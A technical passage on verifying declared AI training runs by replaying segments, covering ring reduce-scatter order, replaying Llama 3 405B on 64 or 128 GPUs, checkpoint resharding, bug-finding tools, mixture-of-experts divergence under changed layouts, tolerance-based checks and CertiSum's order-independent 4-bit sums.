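As in EasyScale, the inspector's 128 GPUs can run the replicas one after another. Each GPU adds up the gradients for its own part of the model, so summing over replicas needs no network traffic. The difficulty is adding the gradients in the same order as the original run.

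In the original run, FSDP combined the gradients with a reduce-scatter, most likely over a ring. *SpCCL* (2026), which extends NCCLX to send sparse data more efficiently, reports that the ring is the only reduce-scatter method available on the Perlmutter supercomputer. Meta's 2024 version of NCCLX may have offered others, but NCCLX is based on NCCL, where the ring is standard.

The starting points differ slightly between a ring all-reduce and a ring reduce-scatter. In an all-reduce, the first chunk can start at the first GPU, as in the three-GPU example in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), because every GPU eventually receives all the chunks. In a reduce-scatter, each chunk's sum must end at the rank that keeps it, so it starts at the next rank in the ring. With four replicas and gradients g₀ to g₃, the sums are:

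chunk 0: ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₀  
chunk 1: ((g₂ + g₃) + g₀) + g₁  
chunk 2: ((g₃ + g₀) + g₁) + g₂  
chunk 3: ((g₀ + g₁) + g₂) + g₃

Some implementations split each chunk again to save time. *MSCCL++* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for writing collectives, describes a version in which a GPU adds one half of a chunk while it transfers the other. Both halves travel round the ring in the same direction, so the order of addition stays the same.

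An inspector who runs replicas 0 to 3 in turn can add only chunk 3 as the gradients arrive:

1. After replica 0, the inspector starts the sum for chunk 3 and stores the other three chunks of g₀, because their sums begin with later replicas.
2. After replica 1, the inspector adds to chunk 3, starts chunk 0, and stores two chunks of g₁.
3. After replica 2, the inspector adds to chunks 3 and 0, starts chunk 1, and stores one chunk of g₂.
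4. After replica 3, the inspector adds to chunks 3, 0 and 1, starts chunk 2, and finishes the sums with the six stored chunks.

The six stored chunks add up to one and a half gradients. With n replicas, the inspector must store (n − 1)/2 gradients, which is 63.5 for Llama 3. A full FP32 gradient is 1.62 terabytes, so the chunks total 103 terabytes, or 6.4 terabytes for each of the inspector's 16 servers. If a step takes 13 minutes, each server has to write an average of 8 gigabytes per second and read it all back. Fast disks could manage this, but the inspector would have to plan for it.

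Alternatively, the inspector can run every replica twice except the last. In the first pass, each chunk's sum starts at the correct replica and continues to the last one. In the second pass, the inspector starts again from the first replica and adds the missing terms. Four replicas take seven runs, and 128 take 255. As a compromise, the inspector can repeat only the earliest replicas, which have the most chunks to store. Repeating the first 38 of 128 halves the storage and takes 30 per cent more computing time.

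If the developer had chosen another order of addition before training, the inspector would need much less memory. The table compares the options for 128 replicas on 128 GPUs. The memory figures include the gradient the GPU is computing.

| Order of addition | Gradients held at the peak | Memory per GPU | Replica runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| By replica number | 2 | 25 GB | 128 |
| Pairwise tree | 8 | 101 GB | 128 |
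| Ring, storing chunks | 65.5 | 830 GB | 128 |
| Ring, repeating replicas | 2 | 25 GB | 255 |

Replaying the tree takes little memory because the inspector can finish one branch before starting the next, as in Open-1B's binary-carry fold. But developers have a reason to prefer the ring, which was faster than the tree in *SpCCL*'s all-reduce tests with both 50 and 512 megabytes of data. Adding in order of replica number, as Open-1B does within a node, is easiest for the inspector but requires a custom collective.

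All this assumes that the ring connects the replicas in numerical order. Any other order works as well if the developer recorded it, because the inspector can run the replicas in that order. But NCCL splits each array over several channels, and if the channels use different rings, no single order matches them all, so the inspector has to store more.

### Memory and time on 128 GPUs

The published figures allow an estimate for a step in the second configuration. It rests on these assumptions:

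- The inspector uses the same H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and they reach the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reports for the original run.
- Each token takes 2.44 trillion operations, which is Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 15.6 trillion training tokens.
- The saved state has 12 bytes per weight, made up of an FP32 weight and two FP32 Adam averages.
- During the step, each GPU also needs a BF16 copy of its weights, at 2 bytes each, and FP32 gradients, at 4 bytes each.
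- The inspector adds the gradients by replica number, so no chunks have to be stored.

A step processes 2,048 × 8,192 = 16.8 million tokens, which takes 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the original 16,384 GPUs take 6.2 seconds. A cluster of 128 GPUs has to run the 128 replicas one after another, at about 6.2 seconds each, so a step takes about 13 minutes.

| Per GPU | Original run | 128 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
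|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and Adam averages | 0.3 GB | 38 GB | 76 GB |
| BF16 copy of the weights | 6.3 GB | 6.3 GB | 13 GB |
| Current gradient | 13 GB | 13 GB | 25 GB |
| Running sum over replicas | – | 13 GB | 25 GB |
| Total before intermediate results | 19 GB | 70 GB | 139 GB |
| Time per step | 6.2 seconds | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

The saved state takes up much more of each GPU's memory in a replay because FSDP originally spread it over 128 replicas, and the inspector has only one. The total of 70 gigabytes per GPU leaves 10 gigabytes for intermediate results, compared with about 60 in the original run. Ten gigabytes is probably too little for 16 sequences, but the inspector can free memory without changing the arithmetic by keeping the saved state and the running sum in the servers' main memory. The GPU doesn't need the saved state until the end of the step, and it needs the running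 sum only briefly after each replica. Moving both would take about 400 gigabytes of main memory per server and bring the GPU's memory use back down to that of the original run.

The optimizer update should still run on the GPU because a CPU may round differently, but the inspector can load the state back in portions.

The inspector may be able to recover part of the pipeline's 12 per cent idle time by starting each replica before the previous one has left the pipeline. But copying data and reproducing the ring order take extra time, and repeating the replicas for the ring would double the 13 minutes to about 27. In practice, a step would therefore take at least 128 times as long as in the original run.

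A segment of 100 steps would take 22 hours, or 44 if the inspector repeats the replicas. Meta planned the learning rate schedule for 1.2 million steps, so replaying one step in a thousand would take about 11 days on 128 GPUs, as long as the sampled steps come in segments that start at a saved state.

Each saved state is also large, at 4.9 terabytes (12 bytes per weight). Saving one every 100 steps would take 58 petabytes over the whole run, about a quarter of the 240-petabyte storage system that Meta used. Meta had reason to save states often, since the run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. But it would have to keep the old states for an inspection, whereas recovering from a failure requires only the latest one.

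### Going down to 64 GPUs

With 64 GPUs, the inspector can keep the eight tensor shards and merge the pipeline stages in pairs, leaving eight stages. The saved state alone would take up 76 of each GPU's 80 gigabytes, so it has to go into main memory, along with the running sum. Together they take about 800 gigabytes per server. Each GPU still holds 38 gigabytes of weights and gradients, leaving 42 gigabytes for intermediate results.

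That may be too little. The inspector needs at least eight sequences in the pipeline at once to keep the eight stages busy. Each GPU holds 16 pieces of the model, so with eight sequences it must store as many intermediate results as an original GPU, which held eight pieces and processed 16 sequences. The usual remedy is to recompute intermediate results in the backward pass, which reproduces them exactly if the kernels are deterministic. Chu and colleagues found that training a shrunken version of the model was 17.5 per cent faster without recomputation. At that rate, recomputation would raise the replay time from 27 to about 31 minutes per step, or just over an hour if the inspector also repeats the replicas.

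The 16 sequences of a replica would then go through the pipeline in two rounds of eight. This doesn't change the gradient if the GPU adds the second round's gradients one by one to the sum from the first and only then combines replicas.

With 32 GPUs, the BF16 weights and the current gradient alone would take up 76 gigabytes per GPU, so the inspector would also have to move parts of these in and out of memory during each pass. A cluster of 64 GPUs is therefore about the smallest that can replay this run without such swapping.

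### Loading the checkpoint on fewer GPUs

Before the replay can start, the inspector has to reshard the checkpoint, because each of Meta's GPUs saved its own part of the state. For example, a feed-forward matrix has 872 million weights. Tensor parallelism cuts it into eight shards, and if FSDP divides each shard evenly over 128 replicas, each of the matrix's Adam averages is split into 1,024 pieces of about 850,000 entries. An inspector with 128 GPUs needs each average in eight pieces.

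Ordinary distributed checkpoints work only with the layout they were saved with. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) removes this restriction with a format that stores one consolidated copy of each parameter and a description of which fragment belongs to which rank. When a job starts with a new layout, each rank looks up its fragments and loads them. The method was designed for jobs that lose machines or gain spare ones. Later systems such as *LiveR* rearrange the state while the job runs.

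Resharding only moves numbers, so it is exact as long as the software doesn't convert them to a lower-precision format. An inspector who loaded weights saved in BF16 instead of FP32 would start from a rounded state, and the replay would fail at the first step.

The data loaders' positions have to be resharded too. Chu and colleagues write that each data-parallel group received its own batches, so a checkpoint for 128 replicas should contain 128 loader positions. The inspector needs all of them to give every virtual rank the right sequences.

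### Checking that two layouts compute the same function

Software that merges stages or imitates ranks can have bugs, which make an honest run fail the replay just as rounding does. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) examined the commit logs and bug reports of three training frameworks and found 25 to 28 bugs in each that came from splitting work over GPUs. Some left out a collective, and others added values from the wrong group of GPUs.

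The tool TrainVerify looks for such mistakes with a mathematical proof. It starts from two descriptions of one training step. The first defines the model as if a single device computed it. The second, the execution plan, lists the operations and messages of every GPU. TrainVerify turns both into formulas with symbols in place of numbers, and an automated solver checks whether they give the same result for every possible input.

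Lu and colleagues illustrate this with four GPUs in two data-parallel groups of two tensor shards each. In the backward pass, each GPU has a partial result, r₀ to r₃. GPUs 2 and 3 should both end up with r₂ + r₃. If the code mistakenly runs the all-reduce over all four GPUs, both get r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and the solver reports that the formulas don't match.

A direct proof for hundreds of billions of weights would take too long. TrainVerify therefore proves the result for small matrices with the same structure and uses a general argument to extend it to the large ones. It also cuts the model into stages, proves them in parallel, and links the proofs. Lu and colleagues verified plans for Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and for DeepSeek-V3 with 16, 236 and 671 billion. Verifying the largest took up to 47 hours. Lu and colleagues generated the plans with the framework nnScaler, so their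 result for Llama 3 405B doesn't cover the code that Meta ran.

TrainVerify can't show whether two layouts round the same way, because its solver uses exact real numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order of addition. It would accept any of the four ring orders above for any chunk. It also doesn't check the kernels or the communication library, where most of the rounding happens.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs the distributed program for one training step and compares its intermediate results with those of a trusted single-GPU version. To find how much difference is normal, it first runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error, and measures how far each intermediate result moves. Larger differences between the distributed and single-GPU versions point to a bug. To find the faulty module, TTrace then feeds both versions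 the same inputs at every module, so that an error in one module doesn't spread to the next. Jiang, Fu and colleagues rejected a proof-based approach because custom GPU kernels are hard to turn into formulas and the solver can take too long.

TTrace found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, including in runs that used BF16 or an 8-bit format. One mistake in the word embeddings appeared only with tensor parallelism. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to deviate by 3 per cent, whereas TTrace needs only one step to detect such a bug.

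The reference has to fit on one device, so developers usually test a smaller version of the model. Lu and colleagues argue that small tests can miss bugs that appear only at full scale. Passing a test on a smaller Llama 3 would therefore make a replay program more credible but wouldn't fully validate it.

TTrace accepts any difference below its threshold, so two layouts can pass even if their state hashes don't match. It is more useful to an inspector who tolerates small deviations, because its thresholds show how much rounding error to expect in each part of the model. But the thresholds apply to a single step, and rounding differences can grow over a segment.

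The inspector needs a bitwise comparison, like the one Chu and colleagues use for pipelines, to find out whether a replay program rounds as the original run did. Before training starts, the developer could run a few steps on both the full cluster and the smaller one and publish both sets of hashes. This would take very little of the cluster's time and show whether the replay software works before anyone uses it to check the developer's claims.

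### What the inspector may change

The table lists the changes that a faithful replay allows, assuming that the original run used deterministic kernels and pinned collectives.

| Part of the run | May the inspector change it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pipeline stages | Yes | Any sums across stages, such as the gradient norm, must keep their order |
| Pipeline schedule | Yes | Each replica must finish its own gradient sum before the replicas combine theirs |
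| Tensor shards | No | Other shapes change the partial sums, which the run rounds to BF16 |
| Context shards | No | The backward pass adds partial gradients across them in every layer |
| Expert shards, in models that have them | No | They affect which gradients are added together, and in what order |
| Number of replicas running at once | Yes | The inspector must add the gradients in the original order, chunk by chunk |
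| Sequences in each replica and micro-batch | No | Regrouping them changes the gradient sum |
| Location of the saved state | Yes | The numbers must stay in their original format |
| Recomputing intermediate results | Yes | The kernels must be deterministic |
| GPU type, kernels and library versions | No | They determine the order of addition inside each GPU |

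## Eighty mixture-of-experts runs: what a replay under another layout produces

An inspector whose cluster can't keep the original tensor, context or expert shards has to replay the run in another layout, so the result won't match bit for bit. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured the size of this mismatch for small mixture-of-experts models. Across 80 training runs, changing the layout never made the model noticeably better or worse. But after about 1,200 steps, its predictions differed from the original model's almost as much as if training had started from different random weights.

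### The runs and the controls

Xin's basic model has 25 million weights, of which about 10 million are active for any one token. Each of its six layers has 16 experts, and the router sends each token to four of them. Training covered 20 million tokens of educational web text in 1,221 steps, with 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step. Two larger versions have 68 and 117 million weights.

A layout here is a pair of numbers giving how many processes share the batch and how many of them share one set of experts. In the layout (8, 4), eight processes take four sequences each and form two groups of four, and each process holds four experts. Xin trained the basic model in nine layouts of one to eight processes, with the same starting weights, data order and batch each time. Most runs used FP32 on CPUs. The rest ran on a GPU in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits.

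Before training, Xin checked that repeating a run in the same layout gave identical bits and that checkpoints moved between layouts unchanged. Xin also required each layout's gradients to match those of a single process to within one part in 10,000, but that tolerance is loose for FP32 and could miss a small bug. Better evidence against such a bug comes from control runs in which Xin flipped the last bit of one weight, because these diverged from the original just as the runs with other layouts did.

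Other control runs used a new random seed, which gives different starting weights, or the same data in a new order. Xin used the KL divergence to compare the runs' predictions for 16,384 tokens that the models had not trained on. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

| Change from the reference run | Runs | KL at step 8 | KL at the end | End value relative to a new seed |
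|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 4 | 0.1 | 0.350 | 1.00 |
| New data order | 3 | 0.001 | 0.512 | 1.46 |
| A rule computed per machine | 9 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.282 | 0.80 |
| Different layout | 8 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.280 | 0.80 |
| One weight changed in its last bit | 3 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.283 | 0.81 |
| Different number of CPU threads | 1 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.277 | 0.79 |

### From the last bit to a different model

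After a change of layout, the divergence grew from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at step 8 to 0.02 at step 64, doubling every two and a half steps on average. It then rose only 14-fold over the remaining 1,157 steps, to 0.28. From step 32 on, the eight changed layouts, the last-bit changes and the changed thread count all followed the same curve. Halving the number of processes takes the model as far from the original as dividing that number by eight, so an inspector gains nothing by choosing a layout that resembles the original.

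At the end of training, the original model and one trained in another layout agreed on the most likely next token 69 per cent of the time (66 per cent for the original and a model trained with a new seed). Their routers made different choices in 92 per cent of cases. The two models are still more closely related than models from different seeds. Moving in a straight line between their weights raises the loss by at most about 0.42, compared with about 3.5 between two seeds.

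The final loss was between 4.576 and 4.610 in all nine layouts and between 4.582 and 4.626 for the new seeds. Changing the data order made no visible difference to the loss either. If a replay reaches the declared loss, an inspector therefore learns very little about whether the declared run took place.

Xin repeated the experiment with a dense model, which has one feed-forward block of the same active size instead of the experts. In FP32, changing the layout moved the dense model only 0.12 times as far as changing the seed did. At step 128 its divergence was 7 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred-thousandth of the mixture-of-experts model's. In FP16, changing the layout had 0.58 times the effect of changing the seed on the dense model by the end of the run, and 0.81 times on the mixture-of-experts model.

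The size of the rounding errors matters a lot for a dense model, while the mixture-of-experts model gave about the same result at either precision. Large dense models are unlikely to be as stable as Xin's FP32 control, because developers train them in coarser formats. When Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-weight dense model over four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in BF16.

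### Near-ties in the router

For each token, the router scores every expert and picks those with the highest scores. Suppose it picks four experts, and the five best scores for a token are 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 0.70001 and 0.70000. If adding numbers in a different order raises the last score by 0.00002, the fifth expert replaces the fourth. The token then passes through different weights, so the layer's output can change by far more than the rounding error that caused the switch. The two experts also receive different gradients, so their weights differ from the original run's at the next step, which shifts the scores of other tokens.

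Xin calls a routing decision a near-tie if the gap between the scores of the last chosen expert and the best one left out is less than 1 per cent of the spread of that token's scores. At step 16, a change of layout had flipped roughly 60 to 80 of the 98,304 decisions that Xin compared (0.06 to 0.08 per cent). The typical gap in the flipped decisions was several hundred times smaller than in the others. By step 128 most decisions differed, and the size of the gap hardly predicted which ones.

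The first flips happen at near-ties, as expected, because a tiny change can only flip a close decision. The dense control is stronger evidence that the router causes the divergence, though Xin's mixture-of-experts models also differ from the control in that they limit how many tokens each expert accepts.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the router's role more directly in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, using a finished model with 30 billion weights. They ran the model in one software package to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then recomputed the probabilities of the same tokens in another. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When they forced the second package to use the experts the first had chosen, the KL divergence between the two sets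 of probabilities fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a dense model with 8 billion weights.

An inspector could borrow this method if the developer recorded which experts each token used. The record would be large, about 8 gigabytes at one byte per choice for a step with 16.8 million tokens, 60 mixture-of-experts layers and eight experts per token. The inspector should compute its own scores and accept a recorded choice that differs from its own only when the scores nearly tie. Otherwise the developer could dictate the routing. Ma and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, but its value for inspections is untested.

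Newer models tend to have many small experts. Xin tried 8 to 64 experts, adjusting their size and the number used per token so that the model's total and active sizes stayed the same. All these runs used FP16.

| Experts | Experts per token | Near-ties early in training | Routing decisions that differ at the end | Final KL relative to a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% | 68% | 0.80 |
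| 16 | 4 | 6.6% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 16 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.81 |

With more experts, near-ties became more common and the routing less reproducible, but the predictions didn't drift further or start to diverge sooner. At step 32 the divergence was about 3,000 times smaller with 64 experts than with 8, although the two were close by step 64. The early gap is possibly because each token uses 16 experts in the 64-expert model and only two in the 8-expert model, so swapping one changes less of the larger model's layer output. Xin ran only one changed layout per setting, so the early differences may partly be chance.

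### Rules that each machine applies to its own tokens

So far, changing the layout has changed only the order of addition. Some mixture-of-experts software also has rules that depend on which tokens a machine holds, so a new layout changes the calculation itself, and the results would differ even with exact arithmetic.

One such rule caps the number of tokens an expert accepts. Xin's models allow each expert 1.25 times an equal share and drop the excess. A batch of 16,384 tokens, each sent to four of 16 experts, gives an average of 4,096 tokens per expert, so the limit is 5,120. If eight machines each apply the rule to their own 2,048 tokens, the limit per expert on each machine is 640. Suppose one machine sends 700 tokens to an expert and the other seven send 400 each. The total of 3,500 is well under the limit for the whole batch, but the first machine drops 60 tokens.

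Another rule spreads the tokens evenly over the experts by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = N · (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N),

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Take two experts and two machines, one holding computer code and the other prose. All the code goes to expert 1 with a probability of 0.9, and all the prose goes to expert 2 with the same probability. Over the whole batch, both experts are equally busy and the penalty is 1. Computed on each machine separately, it is 1.8, which pushes the router to send code and prose to both experts.

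*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open-source training software computes the penalty separately for each micro-batch. In its test of a model with 43 billion weights, trained on 120 billion tokens, computing the penalty over 128 sequences instead of 8 raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 42.1 to 46.3.

Xin switched both rules from the whole batch to single machines. At step 8, this changed the predictions about 400 times as much as a new layout alone, and by step 16 it had flipped 2.5 to 3.4 per cent of the routing decisions. By step 64, the effects of the two changes were indistinguishable. The final loss was no worse at this scale, but given the results of Qiu and colleagues, that probably doesn't hold for large models.

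An inspector must therefore know whether the original run counted over the tokens of a micro-batch, a GPU, a server or the whole cluster, and count over the same ones. If one GPU imitates eight ranks, it has to keep eight separate counts. Expert parallelism complicates this because the tokens of several ranks reach an expert together. According to *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the number of sequences in one computation is the micro-batch size times the number of ranks that share the experts. With two sequences per rank and 64 such ranks, an expert receives tokens from 128 sequences.

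Rules that cover the whole batch don't change with the layout, but they make it harder to run virtual ranks in turn. The penalty needs the expert counts from every rank before any rank can finish its backward pass, so the inspector would have to run all the forward passes once to collect the counts, or get them from the developer. The counts take up almost no space, and adding them causes no rounding error as long as the software stores them exactly. Qiu and colleagues also describe a version that adds up counts over successive rounds of micro-batches and uses the total so far, so the inspector has to keep the rounds in order. A limit on tokens per expert for the whole batch is harder to handle. It decides which tokens an expert drops in one layer, and this affects the next layer on every rank, so the ranks have to move through the model together.

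Some runs replace the penalty with a bias on each expert's score, which the software adjusts according to the expert's load. The bias carries over from step to step, so the inspector needs it in the checkpoint along with the weights.

### Changing the layout partway through

Most replays start partway through a run. Xin took the original run's checkpoints from steps 128 and 1,024 and continued each to the end in two other layouts, and once more with the last bit of one weight changed.

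| Layout changed at | Share of the run completed | Final KL | Relative to a new seed | Routing decisions that differ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 128 | 10% | 0.12 to 0.13 | about 35% | 58 to 61% |
| Step 1,024 | 84% | 0.007 | about 2% | 15% |

The table exaggerates how much the model's sensitivity to rounding fell, because the effects of the later layout change had only 197 steps to grow, compared with 1,093 for the earlier one. But sensitivity evidently does fall during training, since a run with a different layout from the beginning reached a divergence of 0.07 within 128 steps, ten times what the late change produced in 197.

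Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same pattern across a range of image and language models. Changing one weight early in training reliably led to a different final model, but the same change later did not. The distance between two runs did not grow exponentially over training, so an inspector can't measure the drift over ten steps and extrapolate to a thousand. However, some language models became less stable during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) the longer they had been pre-trained.

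### From 117 million weights to hundreds of billions

Xin's largest model is tiny by current standards. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 685 billion weights for DeepSeek-V3, nearly 6,000 times as many, and describes training on thousands of GPUs. Xin used at most eight processes and did not test tensor or pipeline parallelism.

The main result may hold for larger models, for a few reasons. Across Xin's three model sizes, the final divergence was 0.81, 0.88 and 0.86 times the divergence from a new seed, and at step 32 the two larger models had diverged about 100 times as far as the smallest. Large runs also use coarser rounding. NVIDIA's software can run the router in FP32, which separates scores that a coarser format would round to the same value. But Xin's FP32 models diverged as far as the FP16 ones, so running the router in FP32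 probably wouldn't make a run reproducible in another layout.

Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested a production model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It uses six experts per token, whose outputs can be added in 720 orders. Zhu changed only this order, for one token in one layer. With one short prompt, the 720 orders led to 10 or 11 different continuations, depending on how the software rounded the sum. With a Chinese prompt about a phone call from a friend, some orders produced a story about layoffs and others a story about hiring. But when Zhu rounded the sum as the original software does, the order made no difference in any of the cases tested. The experiment ran on a single CPU and involved no training, so it shows that reordering a sum can change a large model's behaviour, but not how often this happens on real clusters.

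It is much less clear how long the sensitive phase lasts in a large run. Ten per cent of the steps is about 120 in Xin's run but 120,000 in the schedule that Meta planned for Llama 3 405B. If the phase ends after hundreds or thousands of steps regardless of the run's length, almost every segment an inspector draws will come from the stable part. If it takes up a fixed share of the run, many will come from the sensitive phase. Xin's two switching points can't settle this. The learning rate in those runs also stayed constant after the first 100 steps, whereas large runs usually lower it over time.

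### How long a segment can be

An inspector who reproduces the original layout bit for bit can make segments as long as time allows, because no drift accumulates. If the inspector uses another layout and accepts small differences, each extra step makes honest drift harder to distinguish from a false declaration. The first table shows how quickly this happens. At step 8, feeding the model its data in another order had changed its predictions about 240,000 times as much as a new layout had. By the end of the run, the ratio was 1.8. The test may overstate how easily an inspector can detect a false declaration, because a new order changes every batch, and a developer who swapped only a few documents would change the predictions less.

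A replay that uses the wrong rule for expert limits or load balancing is even harder to spot, because the rule's effect was no longer visible at step 64. Early in training, segments for mixture-of-experts models should therefore be a few steps long rather than dozens. Later segments can probably be longer, judging by Xin's run that switched at step 1,024.

Whatever its length, each replay should start from a state the developer recorded, not from where the inspector's previous replay ended. If an inspector checks 1,000 consecutive steps in twenty segments of 50, starting each segment from the developer's record limits the drift in any comparison to 50 steps. Continuing from the previous replay would let drift build up over all 1,000 steps, which was enough in Xin's runs to produce a largely different model.

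Restarting from recorded states is safe only if each segment's end state is the next segment's starting state and the last end state is the released model. Otherwise, a developer could present genuine segments from one run and the weights of another. The inspector can check that the states match by comparing hashes, without repeating any training.

Shorter segments need more checkpoints. Saving one every ten steps of Llama 3 405B's training would take about 580 petabytes of storage, unless the developer regenerates states on request.

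### Short segments within a tolerance

*SciCheck* applies short segments and restarts to very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and replays ten segments of 50 steps. It measures error as the distance between the replayed and recorded weights at the end of a segment, divided by how far the weights moved during that segment. If the weights move by 2.0 and the replay ends 0.1 away from the record, the error is 0.05. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a similar model, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten. The tolerance therefore reflects how well honest work repeats on the verifier's own hardware.

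The main experiment covered 1,620 training runs of three kinds of network. The dishonest runs used altered gradients or wrong training labels, or skipped part of the training and filled the gap with a made-up record. *SciCheck* rejected every run with altered gradients or wrong labels. Runs that skipped 10 per cent of their training passed 31 to 47 per cent of the time, mainly because all ten replays landed on genuine segments. The pass rate fell to between 2 and 4 per cent when 30 per cent was skipped, and to zero at 50 per cent.

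*SciCheck* rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4 per cent for the third, a convolutional image network. Convolution kernels on the GPU don't always repeat their results exactly, so the tolerance for this network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a replay passes even if it misses the recorded weights by most of the distance they moved. The tolerance reached this level without any change of layout, which suggests that deterministic kernels are worth having even for an inspector who doesn't require bit-identical results.

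Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run. *SciCheck* also compares gradient statistics with those of the verifier's own full training run, which brings the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining. Such a reference run would be infeasible for a large model. The comparison also added little, since the replays caught most of the dishonest runs.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a tolerance for gradient differences on larger models, including a language model with 4 billion weights. They replayed honest training on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD GPU and set the tolerance from the largest differences. With a tolerance based on the first 100 steps, at most 0.43 per cent of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. The differences were largest early in training, so this tolerance was cautious for later steps.

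Su and colleagues used segments of up to 4,000 steps, far longer than Xin's results would support. But they fine-tuned existing dense models, and in most tests they trained only a small fraction of the weights, such as 25 million of the 4 billion. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. The limits that Su and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about a mixture-of-experts model in its first weeks of training.

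For such a model, an inspector could set the tolerance by replaying the same segment on its own cluster in two different layouts and measuring how far apart the results are. The inspector would have to do this for each phase of the run, because sensitivity changes during training. Even a carefully set tolerance is no guarantee, since other researchers have shown that such checks can accept some false records.

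## CertiSum: sums that come out the same under any layout

If the order of addition had no effect on the result, an inspector would need neither a tolerance nor the original order. Adding whole numbers has this property, as long as every total fits into the number format. CertiSum (Rhyner et al., November 2026) uses this fact to train language models in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that the newest NVIDIA and AMD chips support directly. In this format, most of the additions in a training step become sums of whole numbers times a shared power of two. CertiSum checks which of these sums the GPU has computed without rounding and recomputes the others exactly. The weights should then be the same, bit for bit, in any layout.

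### When a sum is exact in any order

MXFP4 divides a matrix into blocks of 32 neighbouring numbers. Each block has one scale, which is a power of two, and each number in the block is the scale times one of these values, with a plus or minus sign:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

The format stores each number in four bits, and the shared eight-bit scale brings the average to 4.25 bits per number, compared with 16 in BF16. The GPU multiplies these short numbers but adds the products in FP32.

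All the values in the list are multiples of 0.5, so every number in a block is a whole number between −12 and 12 when measured in units of half the block's scale. If a row contains several blocks, CertiSum uses half the smallest scale as the unit for the whole row, so the numbers in the other blocks become larger whole numbers.

As FP32 holds every whole number up to 2²⁴, a GPU adds whole numbers exactly as long as no partial sum goes beyond that limit. To guarantee this for every order of addition, CertiSum requires

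|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

where the a's and b's are the whole numbers in the two rows. Whichever products the GPU adds first, the partial sum can't be larger than this total.

Take the rows (1.5, −2, 0.5, 3) and (4, 1, −6, 0.5), each from a block with scale 1 whose other 28 entries are zero. In units of 0.5, they are

a = (3, −4, 1, 6)  
b = (8, 2, −12, 1)

The products are 24, −8, −12 and 6, and their sum is 10. One unit of a product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the result is 2.5. The absolute values of the products add up to 50, so every partial sum lies between −50 and 50, whatever the order of addition.

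The condition fails mainly when the scales in a row differ widely. Suppose the four products are 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, because the first and last come from blocks with scales 4,096 times as large as the others. The exact sum is 2. A GPU that adds from left to right gets 0, since 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while a GPU that adds the two large products first gets 2. The check correctly fails because the absolute values of the products add up to 2²⁵ + 2. A check based on the size of the result would miss the problem, because the large products cancel.

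If all the scales are equal, no product exceeds 12 × 12 = 144, so a sum of up to 116,508 terms always passes. Rhyner and colleagues measured real sums during 200 training steps of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. For 99.2 per cent of the entries of the matrix products, FP32 had enough digits to add the terms exactly in any order.

### Checking without adding up the products

Adding up the absolute products for every entry would take about as much work as the matrix product itself. CertiSum therefore begins with a cheaper estimate, based on three statistics that it collects for each row while converting it to MXFP4. These are the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). The total of the absolute products can't exceed any of

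L_a · M_b,  M_a · L_b,  √(Q_a · Q_b).

In the four-term example, L, M and Q are 14, 6 and 62 for the first row and 23, 12 and 213 for the second. The three bounds are 168, 138 and about 115. All are well above the true total of 50 but far below 2²⁴, so the entry passes. This check takes the same work however long the rows are.

The estimate can be too high. Suppose the first row has 4,096 in one block, 1 in the next and zeros elsewhere, and the second row has the 1 and the 4,096 swapped. The two nonzero products are 4,096 each, so the true total is 8,192. But two of the bounds are 4,097 × 4,096 and the third is 4,096² + 1, all slightly over 2²⁴. CertiSum then applies the same bounds to each block of 32 separately and adds the results, which gives 8,192 here. Doing this for all entries takes matrix products with a thirty-second as many terms as the original product.

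If an entry still fails, CertiSum repeats the original matrix product with all the minus signs removed, which gives the sum of the absolute products directly. This calculation can also round, so CertiSum adds a small safety margin. Once a sum of positive terms reaches 2²⁴, it can't drop below it, whether the GPU rounds to the nearest number or towards zero, so rounding can't hide a failure.

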